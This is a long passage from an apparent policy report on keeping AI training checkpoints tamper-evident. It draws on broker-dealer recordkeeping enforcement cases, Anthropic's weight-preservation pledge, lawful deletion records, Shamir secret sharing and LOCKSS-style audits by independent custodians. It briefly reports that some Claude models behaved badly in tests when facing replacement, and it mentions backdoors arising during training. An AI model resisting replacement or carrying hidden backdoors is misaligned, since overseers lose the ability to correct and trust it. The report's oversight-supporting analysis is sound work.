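| The organisation shuts down or changes hands | Undeleted and still readable | Staff, creditors and the custodian | Prepaid storage, and a successor named in advance |

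**Closing the account** bypasses even a compliance-mode lock, as AWS acknowledges, and removes all 200 checkpoints at once. AWS normally lets a customer reopen a closed account for 90 days, so a custodian who checks the archive every month, rather than once a year, would discover the closure in time to object. A yearly check might come after the 90 days have passed.

**Destroying the keys** is harder to notice because the files stay where they are. If one 32-byte key encrypts the whole archive, losing that key makes all 2.8 PB unreadable, yet the locks remain in force and the hashes of the encrypted files still match. An auditor who hashes only the encrypted copy, to avoid seeing the weights, will find nothing wrong, and only a restore drill will reveal the loss.

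The SEC met a similar problem when it revised its rule, which requires outside companies that hold a broker-dealer's records to promise to give them to regulators. Commenters said that cloud providers could not make this promise, because customers often encrypt their files and keep the keys. The SEC now accepts a weaker promise from such providers, to help as far as they can and not to obstruct access. That is reasonable when the firm can and will open the files itself, but it doesn't help if the firm has destroyed the key.

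**A government order** can go to the developer or directly to the storage provider. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Taking a model out of use doesn't erase its weights, but developers should allow for the possibility that a government will ask for erasure.

If the company is sold, the buyer gets the accounts, keys and staff on the same day. The buyer becomes the retaining authority and may care little about the previous owner's promises. In a bankruptcy, whoever winds up the company has to cut costs, and the archive earns nothing while costing $56,000 a month, at a planning figure of $20 per TB per month. The liquidator may stop paying for it or sell the weights to the highest bidder.

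Securities regulators have planned for the failure of a firm that keeps records. The SEC notes that a failing firm may have too few staff to answer requests, so SEC staff may need to use the firm's equipment to reach the records. Cloud providers that make the weaker promise must also agree not to obstruct a trustee who liquidates a broker-dealer. AI developers have no equivalent arrangement by default. The developer in the running example could create one by paying for storage in advance and naming an organisation to take over the archive if the company fails.

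### What went wrong at broker-dealers

From 1997 until the audit-trail option took effect in 2023, broker-dealers had to keep their required electronic records in write-once form. Enforcement cases from those years show how such rules fail. Most of the published failures below involve neglect rather than deliberate wrongdoing.

#### Locks that were never there

In December 2016 FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American securities firms, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for failing to keep records in write-once form. The failures affected millions of records at each firm and hundreds of millions at some, in most cases for long periods. Three of the firms also failed to keep some required records at all. The firms neither admitted nor denied the findings.

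ThinkAdvisor (2016) reports that two Wells Fargo businesses kept about 350 million records outside write-once storage between February 2015 and April 2016. They and three other Wells Fargo businesses paid a combined fine of $5.5 million, which is less than two cents for each of those records.

Fox Business' *FINRA fines Wells Fargo, others $14 million for records' changeable format* points out that FINRA did not say anyone had changed a document. The cases are therefore evidence that locks are often missing, but they don't show how often anyone alters records as a result. Missing locks also make alterations harder to detect, because a changed record on ordinary storage may look the same as an unchanged one.

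#### 47 million deleted messages

In June 2023 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $4 million for deleting about 47 million messages from the first months of 2018 (summary of the order reprinted in Singer 2023, *Securities Industry Commentator*). The bank had begun a project in 2016 to delete old messages that it no longer had to keep, but the deletion software didn't work properly. In June 2019, while trying to find out why, employees ran deletion tasks on the messages from early 2018.

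A bank thought it could safely delete messages from its email archive because the vendor that ran the archive had stated in writing that every message still within its 36-month retention period had a setting that prevented permanent deletion. The vendor had never applied that setting in one email domain, so messages from about 8,700 mailboxes were permanently deleted.

PLANADVISER's *J.P. Morgan Fined $4M for Recordkeeping and Outsourcing Failures* adds that the vendor had given FINRA the same assurance, so the bank and its regulator both relied on a description of the lock. Trying to delete one unimportant message would have revealed the mistake, but only in the affected domain. A developer that stores checkpoints in several buckets should therefore test each one.

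The TRADE's *JP Morgan to pay $4 million civil monetary penalty to SEC* reports that nobody at the bank knew about the loss until October 2019, four months after it happened. According to NBC Chicago, a team collecting records for legal cases noticed the loss, and the bank told the SEC in January 2020. At least 12 investigations had asked for messages that no longer existed. SEC staff ran eight of them, and the bank told only one of those eight teams that its evidence was incomplete.

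The deletion was visible inside the bank for months before most of the affected investigators could have known about it, and that delay matters more for a checkpoint archive than the size of the loss. If an outside custodian had held a list of what the archive should contain, the investigators could have asked the custodian. In its order, the SEC called the effect on the investigations "unknown – and unknowable". An investigator would have to say the same about the effect of deleting a checkpoint with no surviving copy.

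#### Messages that never reached the archive

A larger penalty against the same firm concerned records it never captured. In 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $125 million because it had not preserved text messages and other communications sent over nearly three years, many of them on employees' personal devices. The SEC said its staff had lost access to evidence as a result, in some instances permanently. It also opened investigations into how other financial firms preserved their records.

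The $125 million penalty is about 31 times the later one, though the cases differ in more than the type of failure. The bank reported the deleted emails itself, according to an NYU register of enforcement actions. No retention lock could have saved the text messages, because they never entered the locked system. An engineer who trains a model on a cluster outside the normal pipeline would leave the same kind of gap. The custodian would see no missing numbers, because nobody had announced the run. To find it, an auditor would have to compare the archive with the developer's records of computing time.

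#### Deliberate destruction

The SEC's write-once rule was partly a response to brokers who altered or destroyed order tickets and other records to hide fraud, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA Fines Firms for WORM Problems*. The best-known American case of deliberate destruction is that of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. In October 2001, as the SEC began to ask questions about Enron, Andersen managers repeatedly reminded staff to follow the firm's document retention policy. Staff shredded large amounts of paper and deleted emails, stopping on 9 November, the day after the SEC subpoenaed the firm.

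A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstruction in 2002. In 2005, after the firm had collapsed, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not told the jurors that they could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong.

Arthur Andersen's staff could destroy documents without breaking a storage rule because the firm's policy required them to discard those documents. An executive who wanted to get rid of a checkpoint could similarly use an expiry rule and a reminder about storage costs. The subpoena arrived after weeks of shredding. A legal hold placed on checkpoint 120 when an investigation formally begins could be just as late, whereas a compliance-mode lock would have been in force since the day the archive received the file.

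The scandal led Congress to pass a law in 2002 against destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison. The law would probably cover a checkpoint, but prosecutors have to know that the checkpoint existed, and the custodian's hash would help them show that.

### Anthropic's promise to keep model weights

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company. The promise also covers models in significant internal use, but only from the time it was made. When Anthropic retires a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, and keep the transcripts with the weights.

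The promise does not mention intermediate checkpoints, optimizer state or models that were never deployed. If the developer in the running example made the same promise and released ten models, it would have to keep ten sets of working weights, which take up 20 TB, or 0.7% of the archive. An investigator could still test each released model but could not find out when a backdoor first appeared.

Anthropic made the promise for other reasons, so it would be unfair to criticise it for this. In tests, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement, and the company hopes that preserving weights will make retirement seem less threatening to models. It also wants to keep old models available for research, recognises that some users value them, and thinks models may have interests of their own. Most of these purposes require only the finished weights.

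The time limit is a weakness. The promise lasts at least as long as the company, but it guarantees nothing once a liquidator takes over. It also does not settle what a buyer would have to do after a merger.

Only Anthropic appears able to revise the promise. The published text doesn't mention an outside holder of the weights or anyone who could enforce the promise. Companies do revise their own rules. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* describes a June 2026 rule under which Anthropic kept business customers' traffic on certain models for 30 days to detect misuse. In September, after those customers complained, the company said it would replace the rule with customer-managed controls. That rule concerned customer data, and the company had a sensible reason to change it. But it lasted only about three months, and a checkpoint archive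 may have to last ten years.

*Examining Constitutional AI*, from the think tank Integrity Institute, criticises another Anthropic document on similar grounds. It describes Claude's Constitution, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, as a training tool rather than a binding statement or a source of legal liability. The preservation promise is more concrete because the weights either exist or they don't, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

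Anthropic's *Model deprecations* uses "retired" to mean that requests to a model fail, which would also happen if the company had deleted the weights. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but left it available to paying subscribers, who can see that it still exists. The company has not committed to doing the same for future models. Nothing suggests that it has deleted any weights it promised to keep, but for most retired models the public has to trust the company that the weights still exist.

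#### Proving that the weights still exist

A developer could prove that it still has a model's weights $W$ without showing them to anyone. On the day of release, an auditor visits the company and picks 20 secret random numbers, $r_1$ to $r_{20}$. She computes

$$a_i = H(r_i \,\|\, W)$$

for each one and leaves with the numbers and the answers. Every year she sends the company one unused number. The company has to join it to the weights, hash the result and send back the answer. It can only do this if it still has the complete file. The scheme lasts 20 years, and reading 2 TB at 1 GB per second takes the company 33 minutes each time.

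The random number has to come before the weights. Hash functions read a file from start to finish, so if the number came last, the company could save the function's internal state after hashing the weights, delete them, and still answer correctly. The auditor must also do the calculation on her own machine, or the company could copy all 20 answers.

This proves that the company still has the weights in a given year, but the company could delete them the next day. It also relies on the auditor to keep asking.

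### Good reasons to delete a checkpoint

There are also serious legal and ethical reasons to delete parts of an archive, and a developer that ignores them may break the law.

European law gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have their personal data erased. Suppose a hospital leaks a patient's records and they end up in the training data near the start of the run. The archive would then hold the records, and nearly every later checkpoint may have memorised parts of them. The patient never agreed to this and gains nothing from the archive. A lock that nobody can open for a decade would also stop the developer from erasing her data during that time, even if she had a legal right to have it erased.

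**Illegal material.** In 2023 Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse images among those listed in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, and each copy further harms the victims. A retention setting that runs until 2036 would not be a reasonable justification for keeping them.

**Orders to delete a model.** In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete photos it should not have kept, along with facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos. If a company may keep what it made with improperly obtained or used data, it has little reason to obey the law next time. Keeping a full checkpoint is especially bad because the company could resume training from it.

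**Theft.** The archive holds 200 checkpoints, and a thief needs only one. Checkpoints from before the final stages of training may be more dangerous than the released model, because they have not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. Copies kept by outside parties add more buildings and more people to guard. Broker-dealers made a similar complaint about the SEC's old rule, saying that giving a third party access to their systems "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". The SEC then let firms choose an executive instead of a third party.

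Some of these reasons against keeping an archive are stronger than others. A developer must comply fully with a valid order to delete a model. Privacy law is more flexible. European law, for example, makes an exception for data needed for legal claims, and the developer can limit the harm by encrypting the archive and rarely opening it.

The risk of theft is a good argument for encryption and offline storage, but a weaker one for deletion. A developer already has to protect its newest and most valuable model on machines that thousands of jobs use every day. A sealed tape of an old checkpoint is harder to steal, and it will probably lose value as newer models overtake it. But dangerous knowledge may not become outdated as quickly, so a developer might reasonably decide before training starts to keep fewer full checkpoints from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

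The law can also require a developer to keep data. In 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. A developer needs an open way to resolve conflicts between duties to delete data and duties to preserve it, since an employee who quietly chooses one duty over the other will look the same as one who is hiding something.

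### Recording who removed what, and why

All four reasons justify removing particular files, but they rarely require hiding the removal. A well-designed archive can therefore allow deletion while making secret deletion very difficult.

The SEC's audit-trail requirement is a useful starting point, but the firm must be able to re-create the original record, which would defeat the purpose of a lawful erasure. For checkpoints, the developer needs a deletion record that keeps everything about the removal except the deleted content.

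Suppose a patient's leaked records turn up in the training data between checkpoints 120 and 121.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| What the developer removed | Three documents, which the record identifies by their hashes and their position in the batch order |
| Who asked | The patient, through her lawyer |
| Who approved | The developer's privacy officer and one person at the custodian |
| Reason | A valid request for erasure under European privacy law. The custodian holds the letter in a sealed file |
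| When | The custodian received notice on 3 March and the developer removed the documents on 2 April |
| What the auditor did first | Replayed the interval and confirmed that it led to checkpoint 121 |
| What remains | The rest of the data, both checkpoints and the result of the replay |

The replay has to happen before the three documents are removed, because without them the batches are different and the replay will no longer lead to checkpoint 121. An 11-hour replay with an auditor present preserves most of what an investigator would want to know about the interval. If the developer has to remove a whole checkpoint, the auditor should also run a standard set of tests on it beforehand and keep the scores.

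The request should name the smallest item that satisfies the law. The patient's letter is a reason to remove three documents. Removing checkpoint 121 would require a much stronger argument, and removing all the later checkpoints would require an even stronger one, even though they may have memorised some of the same text.

#### Keeping the remaining hashes valid

If the developer removes a document but leaves its hash in the Merkle tree, the root does not change and the auditor can still check everything else. However, the hash can reveal short or predictable text. Someone who suspects that the document said "Maria Jones has diabetes" can hash that sentence and compare the result with the stored hash.

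The developer can prevent this by adding a random number, called a salt, to each document before hashing it:

$$\text{leaf} = H(0 \,\|\, \text{salt} \,\|\, \text{document}).$$

The archive stores the salt beside the document and destroys both together. The remaining hash shows that a document existed but gives no practical way to test guesses about its contents. The developer has to add the salts when it first builds the tree, because adding them later would change every hash.

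#### Deleting from a locked archive

The developer can keep training data out of the compliance-mode bucket in case some of it has to be deleted. The checkpoints need the strongest lock, but a court may still order the developer to delete one.

The developer can prepare for this by encrypting each checkpoint under its own key and locking only the encrypted file. To delete checkpoint 120, the people who control its key destroy every copy of that key. The locked file stays in place until 2036 or later, but nobody can read it. Destroying keys is also how the archive could be sabotaged, as described earlier, so this method is safe only if no single party can destroy a key and each key opens only one checkpoint. The developer should also ask the court or regulator whether destroying the key is enough. If the order requires deleting the encrypted file too, the developer may be unable to comply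 until the lock ends.

A waiting period, such as 30 days between notice and deletion, gives others time to object. An investigator might need the file, or the custodian might doubt the reason for deleting it. The developer can't wait that long to deal with illegal images. It should cut off access immediately, report the images to the authorities, follow their instructions about what to keep and what to destroy, and send the custodian the deletion record the same day.

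#### False reasons and secret orders

A deletion record shows the reason someone gave, which may be false. An executive could invent a privacy complaint to get rid of a checkpoint. But he would have to forge a letter, persuade someone outside the company to accept it and put his own name on the request. This is much riskier for him than editing an expiry rule, because the record is evidence against him if he is later found out.

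The custodian can also look for patterns in deletion requests. Genuine privacy requests should be scattered through the training data, so requests to delete eight consecutive checkpoints in the same week would be very suspicious. If the custodian publishes the number of deletions each year, without the private details, outsiders can ask about a sudden increase.

Secret government orders are the hardest case. A court may forbid the developer to reveal why it deleted a checkpoint, or even that it did. If the order allows it, the developer can send the custodian a record of the deletion with the reason sealed. If not, the custodian will find the checkpoint missing or unreadable at its next check, with no explanation. The two should agree before the run starts that the custodian will report any such gap without being asked. The developer then does not have to say anything, although a government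 with power over both could order both to keep quiet.

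## Dividing control among independent custodians

A government with power over both a developer and its only custodian can silence them. A lone custodian can also go bankrupt, lose its records or take a bribe. Using several independent custodians reduces these risks, but the developer has to decide what to give them.

In an outside-copy design, custodians hold encrypted checkpoints, shares of the keys, or both, so they can recover a checkpoint without the developer's help. In a commitment-only design, the developer keeps all the data and custodians hold only hashes. The developer fails the check if it can't later produce a file that matches its hash.

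### Keeping all the data with the developer

The commitment-only design suits parties that expect each other to spy. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hypothetical AI agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. One example rule would require developers to commit every checkpoint and its training data to at least one independent body without revealing either. Confidential data would never leave the developer's facility, even in encrypted form.

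Cankaya works out the checking procedure for network traffic, which devices on the cables would hash as it passes. The same procedure would suit a checkpoint archive:

1. The training system sends the root hash of each checkpoint to the custodian, and the developer stores the file.
2. Months or years later, the custodian chooses files at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed room on the developer's site.
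3. The developer feeds those files to at least three isolated computers in the room. The developer trusts one of them, the custodian another and a third party the last. Each computer hashes the files and runs whatever tests the parties have agreed on.
4. If the computers agree, a very short result leaves the room, and the developer sees a copy of everything that goes out.

Any missing or mismatched file counts as a failure. If the computers' results differ, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. A dishonest custodian could cause a mismatch on purpose to signal one bit of secret information each time, so the parties also agree on a limit on such faults.

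The best argument for this design is that it creates no new copy for anyone to steal. It also gives the custodian an advantage over a developer that wants to cheat. Cankaya borrows a principle from cryptography, that cheating isn't worthwhile once the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. The developer has to evade detection every time, because the custodian needs to catch it only once. Custodians can also run new tests on old files, and a developer can't easily prepare for tests that don't exist yet.

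Checking a data centre's traffic requires random sampling, but there are only 200 checkpoints, so the custodian can run the auditor's quick test on all of them by asking for one random block from each. The custodian's own computer must hash the blocks, because otherwise the developer could delete the checkpoints and answer from a saved list of hashes.

A failed check doesn't restore a deleted checkpoint. It may not show who was at fault either, since a mismatch can come from cheating, a cosmic ray or a software bug. Cankaya warns that cheats will blame malfunctions if the custodian is lenient, and that false alarms will wreck the agreement if the custodian treats every bug as cheating.

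*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, suggests responding to unclear evidence in stages. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious area more closely, then demand more intrusive access. In extreme cases, they could ask the developer to switch off its computing clusters during the investigation. The paper also notes that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate.

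A checkpoint archive can avoid most of this by counting every unexplained gap as a failed audit. The contract could allow two weeks to replace a damaged file from tape, after which the failure is final.

Like all fingerprints, these commitments can't show that a checkpoint was genuine when the training system hashed it. Independent devices on the storage network could help, but Cankaya expects checkpoint traffic to be so heavy that the devices could probably record only random samples. Nobody has built the system, and its design is a working draft in which Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes.

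### Giving outsiders something they can restore

A checkpoint copy held outside the company can survive even if the developer wants to destroy it. If an executive destroys the company's copies of checkpoint 120 and every key the company holds, custodians with an encrypted copy and the means to decrypt it can still give the checkpoint to an investigator. They can do the same after a bankruptcy or a fire.

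The custodians are a risk themselves, because they could lose the copy, leak it or conspire to read it. They also depend on the developer to give them the right file. Encrypted data looks random, so a custodian can't tell a real checkpoint from 14 TB of noise. Early in the run, the custodians should decrypt a few randomly chosen copies at the developer's site and check them against the original root hashes.

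A single custodian with the whole key could lose or misuse it. Giving every custodian a copy makes loss unlikely but theft much easier. Threshold secret sharing avoids this tradeoff by splitting the key so that a set number of custodians must cooperate to rebuild it.

### Splitting a key so that any three of five can rebuild it

Padlocks can also divide control of a physical vault, but they become impractical for large groups. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. The cabinet would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. By the same reasoning, a vault that any three of five custodians can open would need 10 locks, and each custodian would carry six keys.

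Shamir's mathematical method gives each person a single number. For three of five, it relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not. Here is the method with a very small key:

1. Write the key as a number, say 42. (A real 32-byte key has up to 78 digits.)
2. Choose a prime number larger than both the key and the number of custodians, say 97. From here on, keep only the remainder after dividing by 97.
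3. Pick two random numbers below 97, say 11 and 5, and use them to form a curve whose value at zero is the key:

$$q(x) = 42 + 11x + 5x^2 \pmod{97}$$

4. Give custodian 1 the value $q(1)$, custodian 2 the value $q(2)$, and so on. The five shares are 58, 84, 23, 69 and 28.
5. After all five custodians confirm that they have their shares, erase the key and the two random numbers.

Any three custodians can work out the curve and read off its value at zero. For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the algebra reduces to

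$$q(0) = 3q(1) - 3q(2) + q(3) = 174 - 252 + 23 = -55 \equiv 42 \pmod{97}.$$

Suppose a thief has only the shares of custodians 1 and 2. He can use the same formula to work out that the key is $q(3) - 78$. But $q(3)$ could be any number from 0 to 96, and each possibility gives a different key, so all 97 keys remain equally likely however fast his computer is.

A share is about as long as the key. If each of 200 checkpoints has its own 32-byte key, a custodian holds 200 shares, or about 6.4 KB.

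Shamir's basic method does not reveal which custodian submitted a false share. But the custodians can try all ten possible groups of three shares and check each decrypted file against the checkpoint's root hash. If at least three shares are genuine, at least one group will produce the correct key.

The custodians can also renew their shares by drawing a new curve that has the same value at zero. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so a thief who steals one share before each of three renewals still can't rebuild the key. Each custodian has to destroy the old share, because three old shares from the same curve would still rebuild the key. Later cryptographers found ways to renew shares without reassembling the key.

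### The odds of loss and theft

Suppose that, over the archive's ten years, each custodian has a 0.1 chance of losing what it holds and a separate 0.1 chance of leaking it. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured them. If the custodians fail independently, the chance that at least three of five lose their shares is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.1)^i(0.9)^{5-i} = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 \approx 0.0086.$$

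The chance that at least three shares leak is the same.

| What the custodians hold | Chance of losing it for good | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One readable copy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Five readable copies | 0.00001 | 0.41 |
| Five key shares, any two rebuild the key | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| Five key shares, any three rebuild it | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| Five key shares, any four rebuild it | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
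| Five key shares, all needed | 0.41 | 0.00001 |

With five readable copies, losing all of them is very unlikely, but there is a 41% chance that at least one leaks. Requiring more shares to recover the checkpoint makes theft harder but loss more likely. Adding custodians can reduce both risks. When recovery requires four of seven shares, the chances of theft and loss are each 0.27%.

It helps even more if the custodians replace lost shares and renew all of them every year. Three custodians would then have to fail within the same year for the key to be lost. If the risks are spread evenly over the ten years, the ten-year chance of losing the key falls from 0.0086 to about 0.0001. The chance of a thief collecting three usable shares falls by the same amount. Renewal protects against theft even if nobody notices that a share has leaked.

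### Archives that check one another

The custodians can replace a lost copy only if they notice the loss. Libraries have long dealt with this problem using LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a preservation system from Stanford University in which each library keeps a full copy of the journals it subscribes to.

One library's computer starts a poll by sending a new random number to a random sample of the others. Each of them generates its own random number, hashes both numbers with each file, and sends back the results. The first computer repeats the calculation on its own copy. If its copy of a file differs from the majority's, it fetches a replacement from a library in the majority and checks that too. As in the yearly test of a developer's weights, the new random numbers stop a library that has lost a file from replying with an old hash.

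Votes also help expose tampering. Maniatis, Roussopoulos and colleagues explain in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting* that random damage leaves one library disagreeing with nearly all the others, whereas coordinated tampering produces close votes, which raise an alarm. They simulated a network of 1,000 computers in which an attacker with unlimited resources took over 30% of them. After about two years of attacks, a reader's chance of finding a damaged copy had risen only from 30% to 34%.

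That result does not apply to a handful of checkpoint custodians. Each simulated poll invited 20 computers and needed 10 votes, so five custodians would be too few. CLOCKSS, a closed LOCKSS network of 12 archives, is a closer comparison. In documentation from about 2014, CLOCKSS reports polling each archive's copy roughly every 100 days, so one of the 12 copies was checked about every eight days.

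Checkpoint archives don't normally need a majority vote to decide which copy is correct. LOCKSS relied on voting because journal publishers did not sign their files or supply a list of what each issue contained. Checkpoint custodians already have the root hash, so they can identify a correct copy even if all the others are wrong. They should still adopt LOCKSS's frequent checking and repair, both of which work on encrypted files without anyone having the key.

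To prevent theft, a LOCKSS library sends a replacement only to another library that has previously proved it had the same material. Without such a rule, anyone could ask a custodian for a "repair" and receive a 14 TB checkpoint.

### When custodians fail together

The low probabilities in the table depend on the custodians failing independently. If two of the five belong to the same company and always fail together, the chance of losing a three-of-five key rises from 0.0086 to 0.028. If three do, it rises to 0.1, the same as with a single custodian. The chance of theft rises in the same way.

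A rare event that affects several custodians at once can add more risk than all their separate failures combined. If there is a 1% chance of an event that disables three custodians, the chance of losing the key rises to 1.8%, more than double the original figure.

| What custodians may share | How one event could reach several of them |
|---|---|
| Employer or parent company | One executive gives them all the same order |
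| Software | One flaw opens every system that runs it |
| Cloud provider | One closed account or outage removes several copies |
| Funder | One budget cut ends several contracts |
| Government | One court order covers them all |
| Staff or board members | One corrupt person has access to several shares |

For a three-of-five key, nothing in the left-hand column should reach more than two custodians. This is hard to achieve with software. Maniatis and colleagues assume that an attacker who finds a flaw in one version of the LOCKSS software can quickly take over every computer that runs it. Cankaya has the same worry about the three computers in the sealed room, and wants them to come from different suppliers and share little code. Two custodians could store their key shares in hardware security modules, two on smart cards and one on paper in a safe.

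CLOCKSS would fail this test, although its purpose is different. According to CLOCKSS, the programme that runs LOCKSS also operates the archive under contract, so the 12 copies share an operator and much of their software. CLOCKSS's *Archive Nodes* lists two copies at Stanford, where the software was developed. Six of the 12 are in the United States, and the others are in six different countries. A single US legal order could therefore reach half the copies. The other six would still each hold a complete set of journals, but if a similar share of the custodians of a three-of-five key were in the United States, the order could reach enough of them to reconstruct the key.

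### Each extra copy is another thing to steal

Keeping more copies of a checkpoint makes it less likely to be lost but more likely to leak. Encryption reduces this conflict, but Maniatis and colleagues object that it only replaces the problem of protecting the content with the problem of protecting the key. They avoid long-term secrets because secrets tend to leak over decades and leaks are extremely hard to recover from. Libraries can do without such secrets because each already has the right to read its own journals. An AI developer doesn't want its custodians to read its weights, so it has to keep a secret, such as an encryption key, for years.

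A stolen encrypted copy remains a danger even if the thief can't open it yet. The custodians can renew their shares, and the developer can re-encrypt its own copies with a new key, but the thief's copy will still open with the old one. Someone who steals the tape of checkpoint 120 in 2028 and obtains its key in 2035 will be able to read the checkpoint, whatever the developer did in between. This is a strong reason for Cankaya's rule that even encrypted data should stay in the facility.

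However, the developer in the running example can give outsiders a copy without making an extra one. It already writes two sets of tapes and sends one to a distant vault, which an independent company could run. The risk of theft still rises if that company guards the vault less carefully than the developer would, so the auditors should inspect the vault.

Baker and colleagues consider the same conflict for training data and users' prompts that companies store for inspectors. They suggest keeping data only briefly, perhaps for days, or letting the inspector choose a random sample from the hashes so that the company stores only that sample. Both would reduce the risk of leaks, but like SciCheck, they would delete files that an investigator may need later. They also suggest encrypted storage in a physically secure building in the data owner's own country, which suits a checkpoint archive much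 better.

A developer might still decide that some models are too dangerous for any outside copy. It can then use commitments alone for those models.

### Choosing and paying custodians

A party that is a bad choice for one role may be a good choice for another. A rival AI company has a reason to steal weights, but it also has a strong reason to report a missing checkpoint, so it could safely hold hashes. A university library or national archive is used to keeping things for decades but may have little experience guarding them against foreign intelligence services, so it would be better suited to holding a key share than a readable copy.

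Key shares are short random numbers, so they can go abroad more easily than checkpoints. Export rules may restrict sending advanced model weights to another country, possibly even encrypted ones, so the developer should get legal advice before moving any tapes abroad. If no more than two of the five holders are in any one country, no government acting alone can force three of them to open a checkpoint or destroy their shares. Countries that routinely enforce each other's court orders should count as one.

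If all the tapes are kept in the home country, its government can still destroy every copy. Custodians abroad could reveal the destruction, but they could restore the checkpoint only if a tape were also stored abroad.

Funding can also compromise a custodian's independence. A custodian may hesitate to report a problem if the developer can cancel its annual fee. The developer should pay for the full term in advance, into an account from which it can't withdraw the money. Free Government Information, a library website, summarises a paper by members of the LOCKSS team. The paper lists economic and organisational failure among the threats to digital archives and recommends using many organisations with separate budgets.

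The contract for checkpoint 120 should run at least until the end of 2036, as its lock does, and for longer if someone extends the lock. It should also:

- let custodians report a missing file to a named regulator or auditor without asking the developer
- stop the developer from dismissing a custodian unless three of the other four agree
- require custodians to disclose any financial or personal ties to the developer
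- name a successor for each custodian, with enough money set aside for the handover.

CLOCKSS has versions of two of these terms. Its conflict-of-interest policy requires directors to disclose conflicts and bars them from voting on matters that involve one (CLOCKSS, 2023). For succession, four of the 12 libraries have agreed to keep preserving the content if the organisation ceases to exist, according to the ISSN International Centre's *CLOCKSS Formalizes Long-Standing Commitments from Four Leading Universities to Ensure Perpetual Preservation* (2018).

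An archive can also outlast its administrator if its members keep their own copies. When the organisation that administered the preservation cooperative MetaArchive prepared to step down, LOCKSS said the members' computers would continue to check and repair one another's content.

### Who may open a checkpoint

Only the board of CLOCKSS, an archive of journals, can release its content. The *Access Policy* requires at least 75% of board members to vote in favour, with no more than two against. The content must also have become unavailable from every provider on the web. Rules for releasing frontier weights should be at least as clear, because a mistaken release can't be reversed.

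The threshold determines how many custodians are needed to open a checkpoint and how many can block access. With a three-of-five key, three custodians can open it over the objections of the other two. If all five had to agree, one stubborn or bribed custodian could block every investigation. Shamir warns that giving each member a veto can paralyse a group.

Three custodians could also misuse this power, so the vault keeper, who holds the encrypted tapes, should not hold a key share. Opening checkpoint 120 without the developer would then require three custodians and the vault keeper to cooperate.

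The custodians should bring their shares to an isolated computer in a sealed room, like the one in Cankaya's design. The computer rebuilds the key, runs the agreed tests and then erases the key and the decrypted weights. Shamir describes a similar machine that combines three executives' shares to sign one company cheque and stores no secret afterwards. Anyone who secretly controls the computer could copy the key while it is in use, but if each checkpoint has its own key, the copy would unlock only that checkpoint.

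### A division of roles for the running example

The developer can combine the two designs by giving hashes to every custodian and an encrypted copy to only one outside party.

| Party | What it holds | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The locked online archive and one set of tapes, under its own keys | Delete the outside tapes or change the custodians' hashes |
| Vault keeper, in the same country but with different owners | The other set of tapes, under the split keys | Read the tapes |
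| Five custodians, in at least three countries | The selection rule, the root hashes and one share of each key | Open a checkpoint or make it unreadable |
| Auditor, whom the custodians choose and pay from the prepaid fund | Nothing after each visit | Take weights or keys off the site |

Each of the five custodians holds the root hashes of the original checkpoints and of the encrypted copies, along with its own key shares. Together these take up less than 20 KB. A leaked hash does little harm, so every custodian should have every hash.

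The parties should also agree in advance on who can authorise each action.

| Action | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Check a hash or ask for a random block | Any one custodian |
| Use the developer's own copy for research | The developer, with an entry in the access log |
| Open an outside tape for a restore drill | The auditor, three custodians and the vault keeper |
| Open an outside tape against the developer's wishes | Three custodians and the vault keeper, after a court order or another event that the contract lists |
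| Delete a checkpoint lawfully | The developer and at least three custodians, who destroy their shares after the waiting period |
| Take over after a bankruptcy | The successor that the contract names, with three custodians' approval |

Suppose an executive orders staff to destroy checkpoints 118 to 125. If the staff defeat the lock and destroy the developer's tapes, the outside tapes will still be in the vault, and three of the five custodians can help an investigator read them. If the executive also bribes the vault keeper to destroy those tapes, the checkpoints will be lost, but all five custodians can still prove that the checkpoints existed.

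The vault is the weakest part of this arrangement. If it has the same 0.1 chance of losing its tapes as a custodian has of losing a share, the outside copy has a 0.108 chance of being unrecoverable, almost entirely because of the vault. A second independent vault would cut that chance to 0.018, but it would raise the chance that a thief gets both a tape and the key, from 0.0009 to 0.0016. On these numbers, a second vault is worthwhile unless stealing a checkpoint would do more than about 100 times as much harm as losing the outside copy. The developer should probably pay for a second vault for an ordinary model, but if the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the risk of theft may outweigh the benefit of even one vault.
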